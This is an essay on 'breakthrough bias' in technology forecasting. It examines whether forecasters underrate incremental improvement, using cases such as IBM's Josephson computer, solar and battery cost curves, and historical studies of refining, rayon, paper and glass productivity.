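# Breakthrough bias and the underestimation of incremental improvement in technology forecasting

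## What breakthrough bias is and how it can be recognised

Breakthrough bias is the tendency to expect technological progress from new inventions and to underrate improvements to technology already in use. Critics accuse forecasters, investors and governments of this bias, often in computing or energy. If they are right, forecasts are predictably too optimistic about technologies still in the laboratory and too pessimistic about those already in production.

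IBM's superconducting computer is a typical case. In the early 1960s the physicist Brian Josephson predicted that pairs of electrons could cross a very thin insulating barrier between two superconductors without resistance. Mody (2016) recounts in *Between research and development* how IBM spent nearly 20 years trying to build a computer from such junctions, which could switch in less than a nanosecond. At its peak the programme employed about 125 people and cost about $20 million a year. Meanwhile the chip industry kept shrinking ordinary silicon circuits without the crippling heat problems engineers had feared. In 1980 an IBM committee under Emerson Pugh estimated that a Josephson chip might someday run three to six times as fast as a silicon chip using the same power. A second study three years later found the technology less likely to work and less competitive if it did. IBM cancelled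 the programme on 23 September 1983.

In that contest, silicon was the *incumbent*, the technology in use, and the Josephson computer was the *challenger*, the new technology proposed to replace it. The Josephson junction was a *breakthrough*, a discrete invention that brings a new working principle or a sudden large gain in performance. Shrinking silicon circuits was *incremental improvement*, or *refinement*, which makes an existing technology better or cheaper without replacing its working principle. The incumbent is a *moving target* because a challenger has to beat it as it will be when the challenger is ready. Pugh's committee tried to allow for this by projecting silicon 15 years ahead.

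The opposite error, *incumbent bias*, is expecting the existing technology to keep its place and underrating a replacement. An engineer in 1950 who expected better vacuum tubes to keep the transistor from replacing them would have shown this bias.

### Hargadon's charge

Andrew Hargadon studies innovation at the University of California, Davis. In *Better batteries or better Electric Vehicles* (2015), he used the term "breakthrough bias" for a tendency he saw among company founders and managers, investors and policy makers to chase "novel technological leaps" rather than smaller improvements. His example was the electric car. Since 2008, Tesla and its supplier Panasonic had roughly halved the cost of Tesla's battery packs and raised their storage capacity by about 60%. They did this by adjusting existing materials and manufacturing methods, without radically changing the chemistry.

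Hargadon's undated essay *The Breakthrough Bias* sets out the general case. (Judging by the posts around it, he seems to have first posted it in 2012, and a picture in the current version dates from March 2015.) He blames the bias on the linear model of innovation, the view that innovation runs from basic research through development to use, and gives two reasons why the bias is harmful.

The old technology stays in service while people wait for the new one. Hargadon recalls a 2007 argument with Al Gore, the former US vice-president, who opposed new coal plants because they would perpetuate merely incremental change. Hargadon thought that China, India and other growing economies would build whatever already worked at scale, that this infrastructure would last 40 to 50 years, and that it was foolish not to take improvements to it seriously. He was right that coal would persist. Evans and Nam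 (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy*, report that global coal supply reached a record 166 exajoules in 2025, 2.8% above the 2014 level that had once looked like a peak. This doesn't mean that money spent on better coal plants would have done more good than money spent on replacing them, and Hargadon doesn't try to show that it would.

His other reason is that even the largest changes may come from refinement. He points out that the internet was 30 years old before it transformed daily life, and that the steam engine was almost a century old when James Watt began making it more efficient. Henry Ford built his mass-produced car from techniques that bicycle makers, foundries, food processors and textile mills had already proved. People who look only for novelty overlook such technologies because they assume that anything already in use would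 have changed the world by now if it were going to.

Much of this concerns where money should go, and a questionable investment does not imply a bad forecast, because a company can fund a long shot that it expects to fail. Rolf Landauer, an IBM physicist known for his scepticism about exotic computing schemes, later wrote that Josephson logic "did deserve real examination". Mody adds that the programme contributed indirectly to work by IBM researchers that won two Nobel Prizes. IBM's spending is therefore weak evidence of how optimistic its forecasters were.

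### Three errors under one name

The phrase "breakthrough bias" covers at least three mistakes, and a forecaster can make any one of them without the others.

The simplest form of breakthrough bias is expecting an invention that does not come. Kevin Bullis complained in MIT Technology Review (2015) that after a decade of battery announcements, almost nothing on the market matched the promised cost and storage. In such cases the forecaster has misjudged the new technology, and a record of how often laboratory results become products would help correct the error.

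A forecaster can also predict a new technology correctly but underestimate how much the incumbent will improve. Suppose a challenger arrives on schedule with twice the performance that the incumbent had when the forecast was made. If the incumbent has tripled its performance in the meantime, the challenger loses. To foresee this, the forecaster needed a good estimate of how fast the incumbent was improving, which closer study of the challenger would not have provided.

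Misplaced credit is the mistake of attributing to one invention the gains that came from decades of later refinement. Someone who credits the first inventor of the steam engine with everything it could do in 1850 will expect the next invention to deliver as much as soon as it arrives. According to Hargadon, this illusion can arise because a technology often seems to appear overnight when the last weak component of a larger system becomes good enough, even though engineers had been working on all the other components for years.

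Real cases, including IBM's, mix these errors. The veterans whom Mody interviewed agree that the cancellation was justified but disagree about why. Some point to shortcomings of the challenger, either memory cells that were hard to shrink or "punch-through", a fault in which a logic gate fails to reset at the end of a clock cycle. Others point to the surprisingly long run of improvement in silicon, the incumbent. It therefore remains unclear how much of the failure came from underrating incremental improvement, the form of breakthrough bias that most interests its critics.

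### What counts as a breakthrough

All of this depends on telling an invention from a refinement, which is often impossible without deciding a few things in advance.

Whether a technology counts as a breakthrough or a refinement can depend on the date. The lithium-ion battery was a breakthrough when it reached the market in 1991, but by 2015 it was the established, refined technology that Hargadon was defending against newer chemistries. Someone who doesn't specify the date can count the same battery as a success for invention or for refinement, whichever suits their argument.

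The level of description matters as much. A new electrode material may overturn what electrode specialists know, yet a carmaker may see only a slightly better battery that fits in the same space. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, addressed this by classifying product changes by whether they overturn the core concepts behind the components and whether they alter how the components fit together. A change that does neither is incremental, one that does only the first is "modular", one that does only the second is "architectural", and one that does both is radical. Henderson and Clark also held that incremental innovation can have large economic consequences, so the size of a change's effect does not determine its class.

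The word "breakthrough" is used in two senses. ThinkProgress' *Breaking the technology breakthrough myth* starts from a dictionary definition of a breakthrough as a sudden advance, and concludes that slow improvement is not one. When Hargadon asks whether the biggest breakthroughs come from incremental improvements, he must mean changes with large effects. In that sense a breakthrough can consist entirely of refinements, so nobody could be biased towards breakthroughs and against refinements. The charge of bias makes sense only if "breakthrough" refers to how new or sudden a change is, whatever its eventual importance.

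The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, offered a rule of this sort in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). The book-summary service SoBrief describes his macroinventions as radical breakthroughs that create something entirely new, and his microinventions as incremental improvements to existing techniques. The rule solves the problem of dates fairly well. The lithium-ion cell was invented once, and all later improvements to it are microinventions, however large their combined effect. The problem of levels remains, because whether something is entirely new depends on how closely one looks. Watt gave the steam engine a separate vessel for condensing steam, so that the main cylinder could stay hot. Hargadon regards this as an efficiency improvement to an old machine, but a historian of condensers might reasonably call it a macroinvention.

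I doubt that any definition removes this

 difficulty, but for judging forecasts a modest convention is enough. The product is whatever the forecaster named, and the date is the date of the forecast. For a prediction made in 2015 about car batteries, better lithium-ion cells are refinement and a cell that works on another principle is a breakthrough.

### Hargadon's own forecasts

Hargadon's essay also contains predictions that can now be checked. He expected all-electric vehicles to reach roughly 3% of the market by 2020, or 10% under the most aggressive policies. He wrote that solar power supplied less than half a percent of energy, and he expected its marginal contribution to stay similarly low for several decades.

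Hargadon's car forecast was accurate. *Trends and developments in electric vehicle markets*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, took 4.6% of global sales in 2020. Two-thirds of these were battery-only, or about 3% of all car sales. By 2025, electric cars had reached 25% of sales, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Battery-only cars made up 65% of these, or about 16% of the whole market. Hargadon made no forecast for 2025, so the later figures don't contradict his number, but they do count against the impression he left that the technology would stay marginal for a long time.

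His solar forecast was much worse, though how much worse depends on the measure. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from the energy think tank Ember, shows solar generation rising from 256 terawatt-hours in 2015 to 2,778 in 2025, just under 9% of the world's electricity. That is still less than 2% of all energy, since 2,778 terawatt-hours is about 10 exajoules and Evans and Nam put total supply at more than 600. This comparison understates solar because it compares electricity with the raw heat content of fuels, most of which is lost in burning them. If "marginal contribution" means a share of growth, the forecast failed badly, because solar met 75% of the growth in electricity demand in 2025.

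Most of this required no new working principle. Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries were already on sale when Hargadon wrote, and manufacturers made them cheaper and better. The average range of a new battery-electric car rose from 200 km in 2015 to about 350 km in 2020. The IEA also credits European emissions standards and subsidies with much of the growth in Europe, so market share is an imperfect measure of how much the technology improved. Still, Hargadon argued that small improvements add up to big advances, and he underestimated their effect in two of his own examples.

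Hargadon's error fits two descriptions. In the market for cars or electricity, it was incumbent bias, because he expected the petrol engine and the coal plant to hold on. At the level of the battery or the solar panel, he underrated the refinement of an existing technology, which is the fault he found in others. He had the materials for a better forecast. In his essay he quotes the economist Rudi Dornbusch's remark that things take longer to happen than people expect and then happen faster, but he applied only the slow half of that pattern to solar power. In his 2015 book, *Sustainable Innovation*, he describes industries that change slowly along a "long fuse" before a "big bang", and in the introduction he even faults the oil company BP for leaving the solar business in 2011, just before it took off.

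### Evidence and anecdote

Even a hundred stories like IBM's would not establish a bias, because people who look for failed inventions will find them. A fair test uses forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out. Each forecast has a date and a measurable quantity, and the sample includes forecasts about incumbents as well as challengers.

The errors must also run in a particular direction, which can be checked by calculating the ratio of actual to forecast performance for each technology. Breakthrough bias should produce ratios mostly above one for incumbents, meaning they did better than expected, and mostly below one for challengers. Incumbent bias should produce the reverse. If the ratios for both groups are above one, forecasters were too cautious about technology in general, and if the ratios scatter evenly around one, they were merely inaccurate. Misplaced credit concerns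 history, so it needs a separate test that measures what an invention could do when it first came into use and how much later refinement added.

A failed forecast is weak evidence of breakthrough bias if the forecaster gave it a low chance of success. In *Black Swans thesis of energy transformation*, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla (2011) suggested that the most common battery by 2020 to 2025 might be a wholly new device, ten times cheaper and ten times more energy-dense. Lithium-ion remained dominant instead, and McKerracher, of the research firm BloombergNEF, shows that the price of its packs fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. Refinement thus achieved the tenfold price cut that Khosla hoped to get from an invention. But he had said that such bets might each have up to a 90% chance of failure, and he expected at least ten great successes from several thousand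 attempts, so a single miss is unsurprising. Only a count of successes across all those bets could show that he was too hopeful.

It also matters whose expectations the evidence records. In October 1982 *National Geographic* reported that IBM hoped to build a prototype Josephson computer within a few years, and Mody describes a company publicity machine that encouraged such coverage. But an internal IBM task force had met at the end of 1980 to decide whether to continue the programme, and 12 of its 15 members had voted to cancel it.

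## How small improvements add up, and why forecasts miss it

Fifty successive improvements of 2% make a product about 2.7 times as good (1.02^50 ≈ 2.7), because each one multiplies the earlier gains. Adding the percentages would give only a doubling, which compounding reaches after about 35 improvements. A doubling in performance would look like a breakthrough if it came in one step.

Small improvements multiply only if each one acts on the whole product. Refining a part that makes up 10% of a car's cost can never make the car more than 10% cheaper.

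Forecasters easily miss gains of this kind. An engineer can name the few improvements already under way, but not the ones colleagues will think of in eight years, so a forecast built from named improvements tends to be too low. However, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) argue in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of steadily improving technologies are predictable even when the specific innovations behind them are not.

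### The experience curve and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that aeroplanes became cheaper to build as manufacturers built more of them. The *experience curve* expresses this as cost = a·x^(−b), where x is the number of units ever produced, a is the cost of the first unit and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so each doubling cuts cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−b), called the *learning rate*.

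A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. After ten doublings, cost falls to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its original level. According to Our World in Data, the price of solar panels fell by 20% with each doubling of installed capacity for more than four decades.

Ten doublings mean a 1,024-fold increase in cumulative production, and each doubling takes as many units as all previous production combined. A factory that has made 1,000 units gets its next 20% saving after another 1,000, but the tenth such saving takes another 512,000. An old product with flat sales therefore improves by less each year, while a new one with fast-growing sales can improve quickly at the same learning rate.

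Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a fixed percentage a year, so that cost depends on time alone. When production grows exponentially, Moore's law is equivalent to an experience curve, in which cost depends on cumulative production. Suppose cost falls as e^(−mt) while cumulative production x grows as e^(qt). Then t = ln(x)/q, and substituting this into the expression for cost gives x^(−m/q), an experience curve with exponent b = m/q.

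In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues checked this relation on 62 technologies and found that the measured values of b were close to m/q. They also compared six candidate laws by *hindcasting*, which means fitting each law to the data before some past date, forecasting later costs and scoring the errors. The experience curve did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined time and cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison.

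The laws part company when production growth slows, because only the experience curve then predicts slower progress. They also carry different advice. If production drives costs down, a government can buy progress by subsidising sales, whereas under Moore's law it need only wait. The data cannot settle this, since falling costs also raise sales. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021) list this uncertain direction of causality among many criticisms of learning curves in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*

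Forecasters who agree on a learning rate can still disagree about how to apply it. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. A forecaster can assume that all producers worldwide learn together, or that regions, designs and cost components each follow their own curve. Both assumptions are defensible, but they produce materially different forecasts.

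### The moving-target test

A rate of improvement is what a forecaster needs to test a challenger's promise. Suppose the challenger promises a saving g over today's incumbent and needs T years to reach the market, while the incumbent's cost falls by r a year. Set the incumbent's cost today at 1. When the challenger arrives it will cost 1 − g, but the incumbent will by then cost (1 − r)^T. The remaining advantage is

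1 − (1 − g)/(1 − r)^T.

If a challenger promises a 30% saving but takes 15 years to arrive, and the incumbent improves by 1.5% a year in the meantime, the challenger costs 0.70 and the incumbent about 0.80, so the saving shrinks to about 12%. Other values of r and T give the following results, where a negative number means that the challenger is more expensive.

| Incumbent's yearly cost cut | Advantage left after 10 years | After 15 years | After 20 years |
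| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5% | 26% | 25% | 23% |
| 1.5% | 19% | 12% | 5% |
| 3% | 5% | −11% | −29% |

A forecaster who compares the challenger with today's product is implicitly using the top row, which assumes no further improvement in that product. If the product improves by 1.5% a year, a five-year delay in a 15-year project removes more than half of the challenger's remaining advantage, although neither the improvement nor the delay would make news. After about 24 years, no advantage remains.

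The test has an exception for improvements that both technologies share. These lower both costs in the same proportion, so they do not reduce the challenger's percentage advantage. A lighter car body, for example, saves energy whether the car runs on petrol or on a battery. If one percentage point of the incumbent's 1.5% yearly gain comes from shared improvements, only the remaining half point counts against the challenger, which keeps an advantage of about 24% after 15 years. A forecaster therefore needs to know where the incumbent's gains come from as well as how large they are.

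The formula also requires the promised saving to be measured against the incumbent technology as it is today. Pugh's committee at IBM had already allowed for silicon's progress in its estimate, so applying the formula to that estimate would count the progress twice.

Steady improvement can also make an expensive technology cheaper than its rival. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) imagined a competitor to solar panels that in 2013 cost only a third as much but was not getting cheaper. With solar prices falling by about 10% a year, solar would become the cheaper of the two after roughly 11 years. Random fluctuations make the actual date uncertain, so they calculated the probability that solar would be cheaper in each year. That probability passes one half at the point where the two prices are expected to cross.

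### Fifty-three technologies

Such calculations are of little use unless past rates of improvement persist, so Farmer and Lafond measured whether they do. They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. To forecast a technology's cost, they started from its latest cost and extended the average rate of change over the past five years. They made every such forecast up to 20 years ahead that their data on 53 technologies allowed, for a total of 6,391.

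Farmer and Lafond's theory also predicts how large the errors should be. The mean squared error, relative to a technology's usual yearly fluctuation, should grow roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new shocks, and the second from misjudging the trend, an error that the forecast repeats every year. With m = 5, the two terms are equal five years ahead, and at 20 years the second is four times the first. A longer history shrinks the second term, and errors did fall as they raised m to 16.

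Actual squared errors were about twice what the simplest version of the formula predicted, because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. Once Farmer and Lafond adjusted for this, the formula matched the errors well over the whole 20 years, though they had chosen the size of the adjustment to fit those errors.

The direction of the errors matters most in judging the charge of breakthrough bias. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias either way in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than the trends implied. Someone who extended recent trends would not have underestimated incremental improvement in these technologies, and would have slightly overestimated it in the long run.

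The sample makes this method look more accurate than it would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. Dropping them makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but the test used each technology's full record, including the years that the forecasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would last.

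Farmer and Lafond chose their data mainly by availability, and 39 of the 53 series are chemicals or metals. Other flaws in the data probably made forecasting harder. For example, the data record the price of a television set without adjusting for how much better the sets became. Farmer and Lafond therefore regard their results as a lower bound on how accurate forecasts could be with better data.

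### Experts against trend lines

Many forecasts of new technology come from *expert elicitation*, in which researchers ask specialists for a central estimate and a range. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such estimates with four trend models. They used six energy technologies that had both old expert forecasts and actual 2019 costs.

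The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central estimates were closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the research centres involved. But both the experts and the models overestimated costs for five of the six.

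Both the experts and the trend models expected too little progress, and excitement about new inventions can't explain the models' error. Meng and colleagues think both forecasts probably fell short because policies and market forces sped up progress in the energy sector beyond its historical rate. If so, only the gap between the expert and model forecasts can count as evidence of human bias, and that gap was measured for six related technologies over at most ten years. The researchers warn against concluding that models are better in general.

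Wind power followed a similar pattern over a shorter period. *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs* reports that costs fell much faster in the five years after a 2015 survey than its respondents had predicted. When the researchers surveyed experts again in 2020, the new cost forecasts for 2050 were 50% lower than the old ones.

The largest recorded forecasting error concerns solar power. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which adds up to 80% over ten years, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

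The modellers knew about experience curves, and many had built them into their models. But they had also limited how fast solar could spread and how far its cost could fall, partly to keep the models from producing implausibly rapid growth. Real costs then repeatedly fell below those limits. The teams call these figures projections, not forecasts, though governments use them to plan. The same models did better on mature fuels such as coal and gas, so their error looks like incumbent bias in the electricity market as much as a failure to appreciate refinement in solar panels.

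Forecasters may also have worried about their reputations. Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though this had happened with solar power.

Forecasters made the opposite error with nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Gambhir and colleagues found that forecasters in the 2010s still overestimated the fall in nuclear costs while underestimating the fall in offshore wind costs. Experts seem to expect moderate progress from every technology, rather than too little from existing ones in general, so they underestimate technologies that improve quickly and overestimate those that don't improve.

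### Reading a ceiling from the start of an S-curve

No exponential trend continues forever, so forecasters usually allow for a slowdown by using an S-curve. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, is L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))). Adoption or performance starts out growing at a nearly constant percentage rate k, grows fastest in absolute terms at the midpoint t₀, then levels off towards a ceiling L. Forecasters estimate k, t₀ and L from the data so far, then extend the curve to predict later values.

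Early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated 10,000 noisy technology adoption curves with known ceilings, each with 50 yearly observations, and fitted an S-curve to them at different stages of adoption. When adoption had reached 5% of its true ceiling, the median fit put the ceiling at only about 0.4 of the correct value. The fits also placed the midpoint seven years away when it was ten years away. The underestimate persisted until adoption had reached 30 to 40% of the ceiling.

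The bias arises because the early part of an S-curve is almost exponential, so a curve with a low ceiling and an early midpoint fits early data nearly as well as one with a high ceiling and a late midpoint. Wagenvoort found the same downward bias with other kinds of noise and with the Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve. Even an unprejudiced forecaster can therefore underrate a growing technology by fitting the standard curve in the usual way.

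His simulations concern adoption, but errors in adoption forecasts can also make cost forecasts wrong. Suppose a forecaster expects only 40% of the cumulative production that occurs. The forecast then omits about 1.3 doublings of production, so at a 20% learning rate the predicted cost is about a third too high.

Wagenvoort also devised a correction. He simulates new curves with the growth rate and noise estimated from the real data, measures how far their fitted ceilings fall short of the true ones, and scales up the original estimate accordingly. In simulations this removed most of the bias. The correction works less well when noise is high, and the noise in the solar record is about five times the level he used in his main tests. His corrected forecast that electric cars could reach about 70% of new sales by 2030 is based on only 15 yearly observations, and he presents it as an illustration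 of the method.

In a later chapter he used 120 historical growth curves to forecast energy use in 2050. His median for solar power, with a 90% range of 13,000 to 470,000 terawatt-hours a year, was higher than nearly all the scenarios in the latest assessment by the UN's climate panel. His median for wind was lower than many of them, so better statistics do not always produce a higher forecast for a growing technology.

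### Where extrapolation fails

Physical limits can restrict how far small improvements add up. A typical coal plant turns about a third of its fuel's heat into electricity. Farmer and Lafond point out that even doubling that would be only a twofold improvement, which solar panels achieve about every seven and a half years. Coal has shown no long-term fall in price over 150 years, and fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal power, which limits how much improving the rest of the plant can lower the total. But a claimed limit needs an argument of this kind, and Way and colleagues could find none for the cost floors in the solar models.

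Trends also break when the price of an input changes. Solar panels became slightly more expensive in early 2021 because the price of polysilicon, their main raw material, had risen sharply. Much of Farmer and Lafond's chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so their hindcasts of those chemicals were not tested against the 1973 oil shock, which raised the price of the industry's main feedstock.

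Selection bias is harder to correct for. Four-fifths of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's initial database were improving significantly, yet Way and colleagues, including Farmer, say that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Capturing carbon dioxide from industrial plants has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. People compile long cost records for products that succeeded, so a forecaster who takes a typical rate of improvement from those records will overestimate how quickly an ordinary technology will improve. The evidence supports the narrower rule that a technology that has improved steadily for years will probably continue to do so for another decade.

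That rule is of little use for a challenger that nobody has yet produced in quantity. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts are poor at estimating the future cost of such a technology, but they can reliably judge how complex its design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers can then borrow the learning rates of older technologies with similar features. When Sievert and colleagues tried this in 2024 on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, their projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

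## How much productivity growth comes from minor improvements

Costs may fall by 20% because engineers made 50 small adjustments or because they installed one new machine, and the experience curve looks the same in both cases. Economists had to go into factories and work out what each change had contributed to tell the two apart, and only a few have done so.

### Rayon plants

DuPont, the American chemical company, gave the economist Samuel Hollander free access to 30 years of cost records from its plants making rayon, an artificial silk made from wood pulp. In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, Hollander (1965) separated the effects of technical change from those of larger-scale production and attributed a very high proportion of the productivity gains to technical change.

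He then classed each technical change as minor or major, depending on whether people skilled in the field would have expected it to be fairly simple or hard to develop. In *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, attributes about 80% of the fall in unit costs to the minor changes.

Hollander's findings are strong evidence that easy changes add up, but much weaker evidence about how refinement compares with invention, because he mostly compared easy refinements with hard ones. A difficult improvement to a spinning machine could count as major even if it introduced no new working principle and the plant went on making rayon in the same way. English chemists had invented the viscose process for making rayon in 1892, and DuPont bought the technology from a French company in 1920, so Hollander's accounts don't cover the breakthrough itself.

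### Four ways to crack petroleum

Oil refining is a better comparison because refiners replaced their basic process several times. Cracking splits the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones that can be sold as petrol. *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (Enos, 1962) compared four cracking processes at their first commercial use and again after years of improvement.

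William Burton's 1913 process heated oil under pressure in batches. The Tube and Tank process, introduced in 1922, ran continuously. Eugene Houdry's process added a catalyst, and the 1942 Fluid process kept a powdered catalyst in motion so that it behaved like a liquid. For each process, Enos estimated the inputs needed to make enough petrol for 100,000 ton-miles of transport. The percentage changes below are calculated from his figures.

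| Step | Labour | Fuel | Raw material | Capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refiners improve Burton, 1913–22 | −84% | −46% | −38% | −23% |
| Tube and Tank replaces Burton, 1922 | +35% | −19% | +6% | −31% |
| Refiners improve Tube and Tank, 1922–38 | −64% | −29% | −42% | −46% |
| Houdry replaces Tube and Tank, 1938 | +7% | −68% | +25% | +43% |
| Fluid replaces Houdry, 1938–42 | −83% | +128% | −26% | −38% |
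| Refiners improve Fluid, 1942–55 | −50% | −67% | −27% | +50% |

Improving a process reduced every input in every period except capital after 1942, and that exception is due to inflation. Enos measured capital in current dollars, and by his own index refinery construction costs more than doubled between 1942 and 1955. Adjusted for that increase, capital per unit of output fell by about a third. Replacing a process, by contrast, usually saved heavily on one or two inputs but used more of the others.

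Logarithms turn these percentage cuts into amounts that can be added together. Measured this way, later improvement accounts for 72% of the total saving in labour between 1913 and 1955, 80% of the saving in fuel, 98% of the saving in raw material, and about half of the saving in capital in current dollars. These shares may be too low, because Enos had no figures for improvements to the Houdry process after 1938, and the calculation includes any such gains in the effect of introducing Fluid.

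Still, the method favours refinement. Refiners have good reason to adopt a new process as soon as it is slightly better than the old one, which by then has had years of improvement. The gain at introduction therefore tends to be small even if the new process has far more potential. *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* reports that fluid cracking, for example, was no more profitable than existing processes in 1942, and that refiners realised its potential only through 50 years of improvements.

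Not all the later improvements were minor. Enos's improvement phase includes building larger units and adopting advances from other industries, and some of those advances may have been inventions in their own right. He also chose only successful processes, so his sample can't show how often a new process leads to no improvement.

### Paper mills

Tremblay (1998), in *Informal Thinkering*, complained that economists had done little such work in the three decades after Hollander and Enos. He spent five to ten working days at each of nine pulp and paper mills in Canada and India, interviewing staff and collecting five to seven years of production and financial records. Large, occasional investments explained little of the difference in performance between mills. Ongoing small investments mattered much more, as did improvements that were never recorded as capital spending.

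But differences between mills are a poor guide to progress in the whole industry. Paper mills usually get their large changes from machinery suppliers, who can sell the same machine to everyone. If every mill bought it, the machine could transform the industry without causing the differences between mills. Tremblay also found that the small investments were often linked to the large ones, which makes it hard to separate their contributions to productivity growth.

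### Where a breakthrough ends

Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman's *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990) tracks the cement, glass and minicomputer industries over several decades. Its productivity series for glass containers shows both jumps and steady gains. One of the jumps came from the automatic bottle-making machine that Michael Owens developed around 1903.

Although jumps are easy to see on the chart, the glass improvements have no clear boundary between large and small, because many are medium-sized. Their sizes roughly follow a pattern in which the second-largest is half as big as the largest, the third-largest is a third as big, and so on.

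Suppose an industry had 50 improvements that followed this pattern exactly. The largest would supply 22% of the total gain, the top five 51% and the top ten 65%. An economist who counted only the largest as a breakthrough would attribute 78% of the gain to minor improvements, while one who counted the top ten as breakthroughs would attribute 35%.

The share of progress credited to minor improvements also depends on when the breakthrough is taken to end. Anderson and Tushman called the period after a jump, when rival versions of the new technology compete until one becomes standard, an "era of ferment". In the three industries they studied, most technical progress came in these eras rather than in the calmer periods that followed. This need not contradict Enos, who would have placed most of that progress in his improvement phase, which begins with the first commercial plant. Breakthroughs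 appear to dominate if they include the whole era of ferment, but refinement does if they end at the first working machine.

The glass series confirms that much of the gain comes after the invention. It also suggests that the gain comes fastest while the technology is still new and unsettled, which a single total for "later improvement" does not show.

### The whole economy

Rayon, petrol, paper and glass are all bulk products made in large plants, where small savings are easy to find and count. Estimates for the whole economy have to be less direct. *A Theory of Growth and Volatility at the Aggregate* (2016) cites evidence that recorded research spending explains only a small fraction of post-war American productivity growth, and suggests that firms also invest in improvements that never take the form of a new product. But the rest of that growth could have many causes besides minor improvements,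 including the delayed effects of old inventions.

In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016) used jobs data from almost all private American firms outside farming between 1983 and 2013 to try to measure the sources of growth. They distinguished between firms improving their own products, firms taking over a rival's market with a better version (which economists call *creative destruction*), and firms creating entirely new products.

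The data do not record products, so the three economists built a model in which each source of growth affects employment differently. A firm that improves its own product sells somewhat more and hires somewhat more people. A firm that captures a rival's product gains a whole line of business, which the rival loses. Many small changes in firms' employment therefore point to firms improving their own products, and many large changes point to creative destruction.

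Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow could not explain the data with either creative destruction or firms' improvements to their own products alone. If creative destruction were the only source of growth, large firms would almost never close in the simplest version of the model, because a firm with many products would have to lose all of them at once. In reality, about 6% of large firms closed each year, compared with 8% of small ones. If firms only improved their own products, no firm would ever enter or close, and in their simulation none would shrink by more than about 25%. They therefore searched for the mix that best matched ten features of the data, such as the share of new jobs at firms that had grown less than threefold in five years.

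An earlier version of *How Destructive is Innovation?* (2019) attributed 73% of productivity growth in 2003–13 to firms improving their own products, up from 59% in 1983–93. The ranking of the sources of growth stayed the same in the published version. But the result depends heavily on how changes in firms are measured, as alternative estimates for 2003–13 show.

| Data used | Own improvement | Creative destruction | New products |
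| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employment, over five years | 73% | 23% | 5% |
| Employment, over one year | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| Adjusted using manufacturers' output | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| Adjusted using manufacturers' productivity | 41% | 49% | 10% |

The last row reverses the ranking because manufacturers' productivity changed more sharply than their employment, and the model counts sharp changes as creative destruction. Productivity is closer to what the economists wanted to measure, since many things besides innovation affect a firm's employment, including the cost of hiring and the time it takes to win customers. But they had productivity figures only for manufacturing and had to apply the adjustment to the entire economy.

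They also assumed that an improvement raises quality by the same average amount whoever makes it, about 7.5% in 1983–93. Over a typical five years in that decade, by their estimate, owners improved 69% of products and rivals improved the other 31%. If a rival's improvement were worth twice as much, creative destruction would supply about 47% of the growth from better products instead of 31%. That figure is rough because changing the assumed size of improvements would also change their estimated frequencies. Rivals' improvements could plausibly be worth more, however. In Jo and Kim's (2026) model, published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, each act of creative destruction adds more to growth than each improvement a firm makes to its own product.

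### Incumbent firms and incremental technology

Even if the 73% figure were reliable, it would not measure incremental improvement, because "incumbent" here means a firm at least five years old, not an established technology. In slides from 2017, Garcia-Macia and colleagues give the Boeing 777 airliner as an example of two sources of growth. It was creative destruction relative to the Airbus A340 and own improvement relative to Boeing's older 747. The technology is the same in both cases, and the classification depends only on which firm owned the displaced product.

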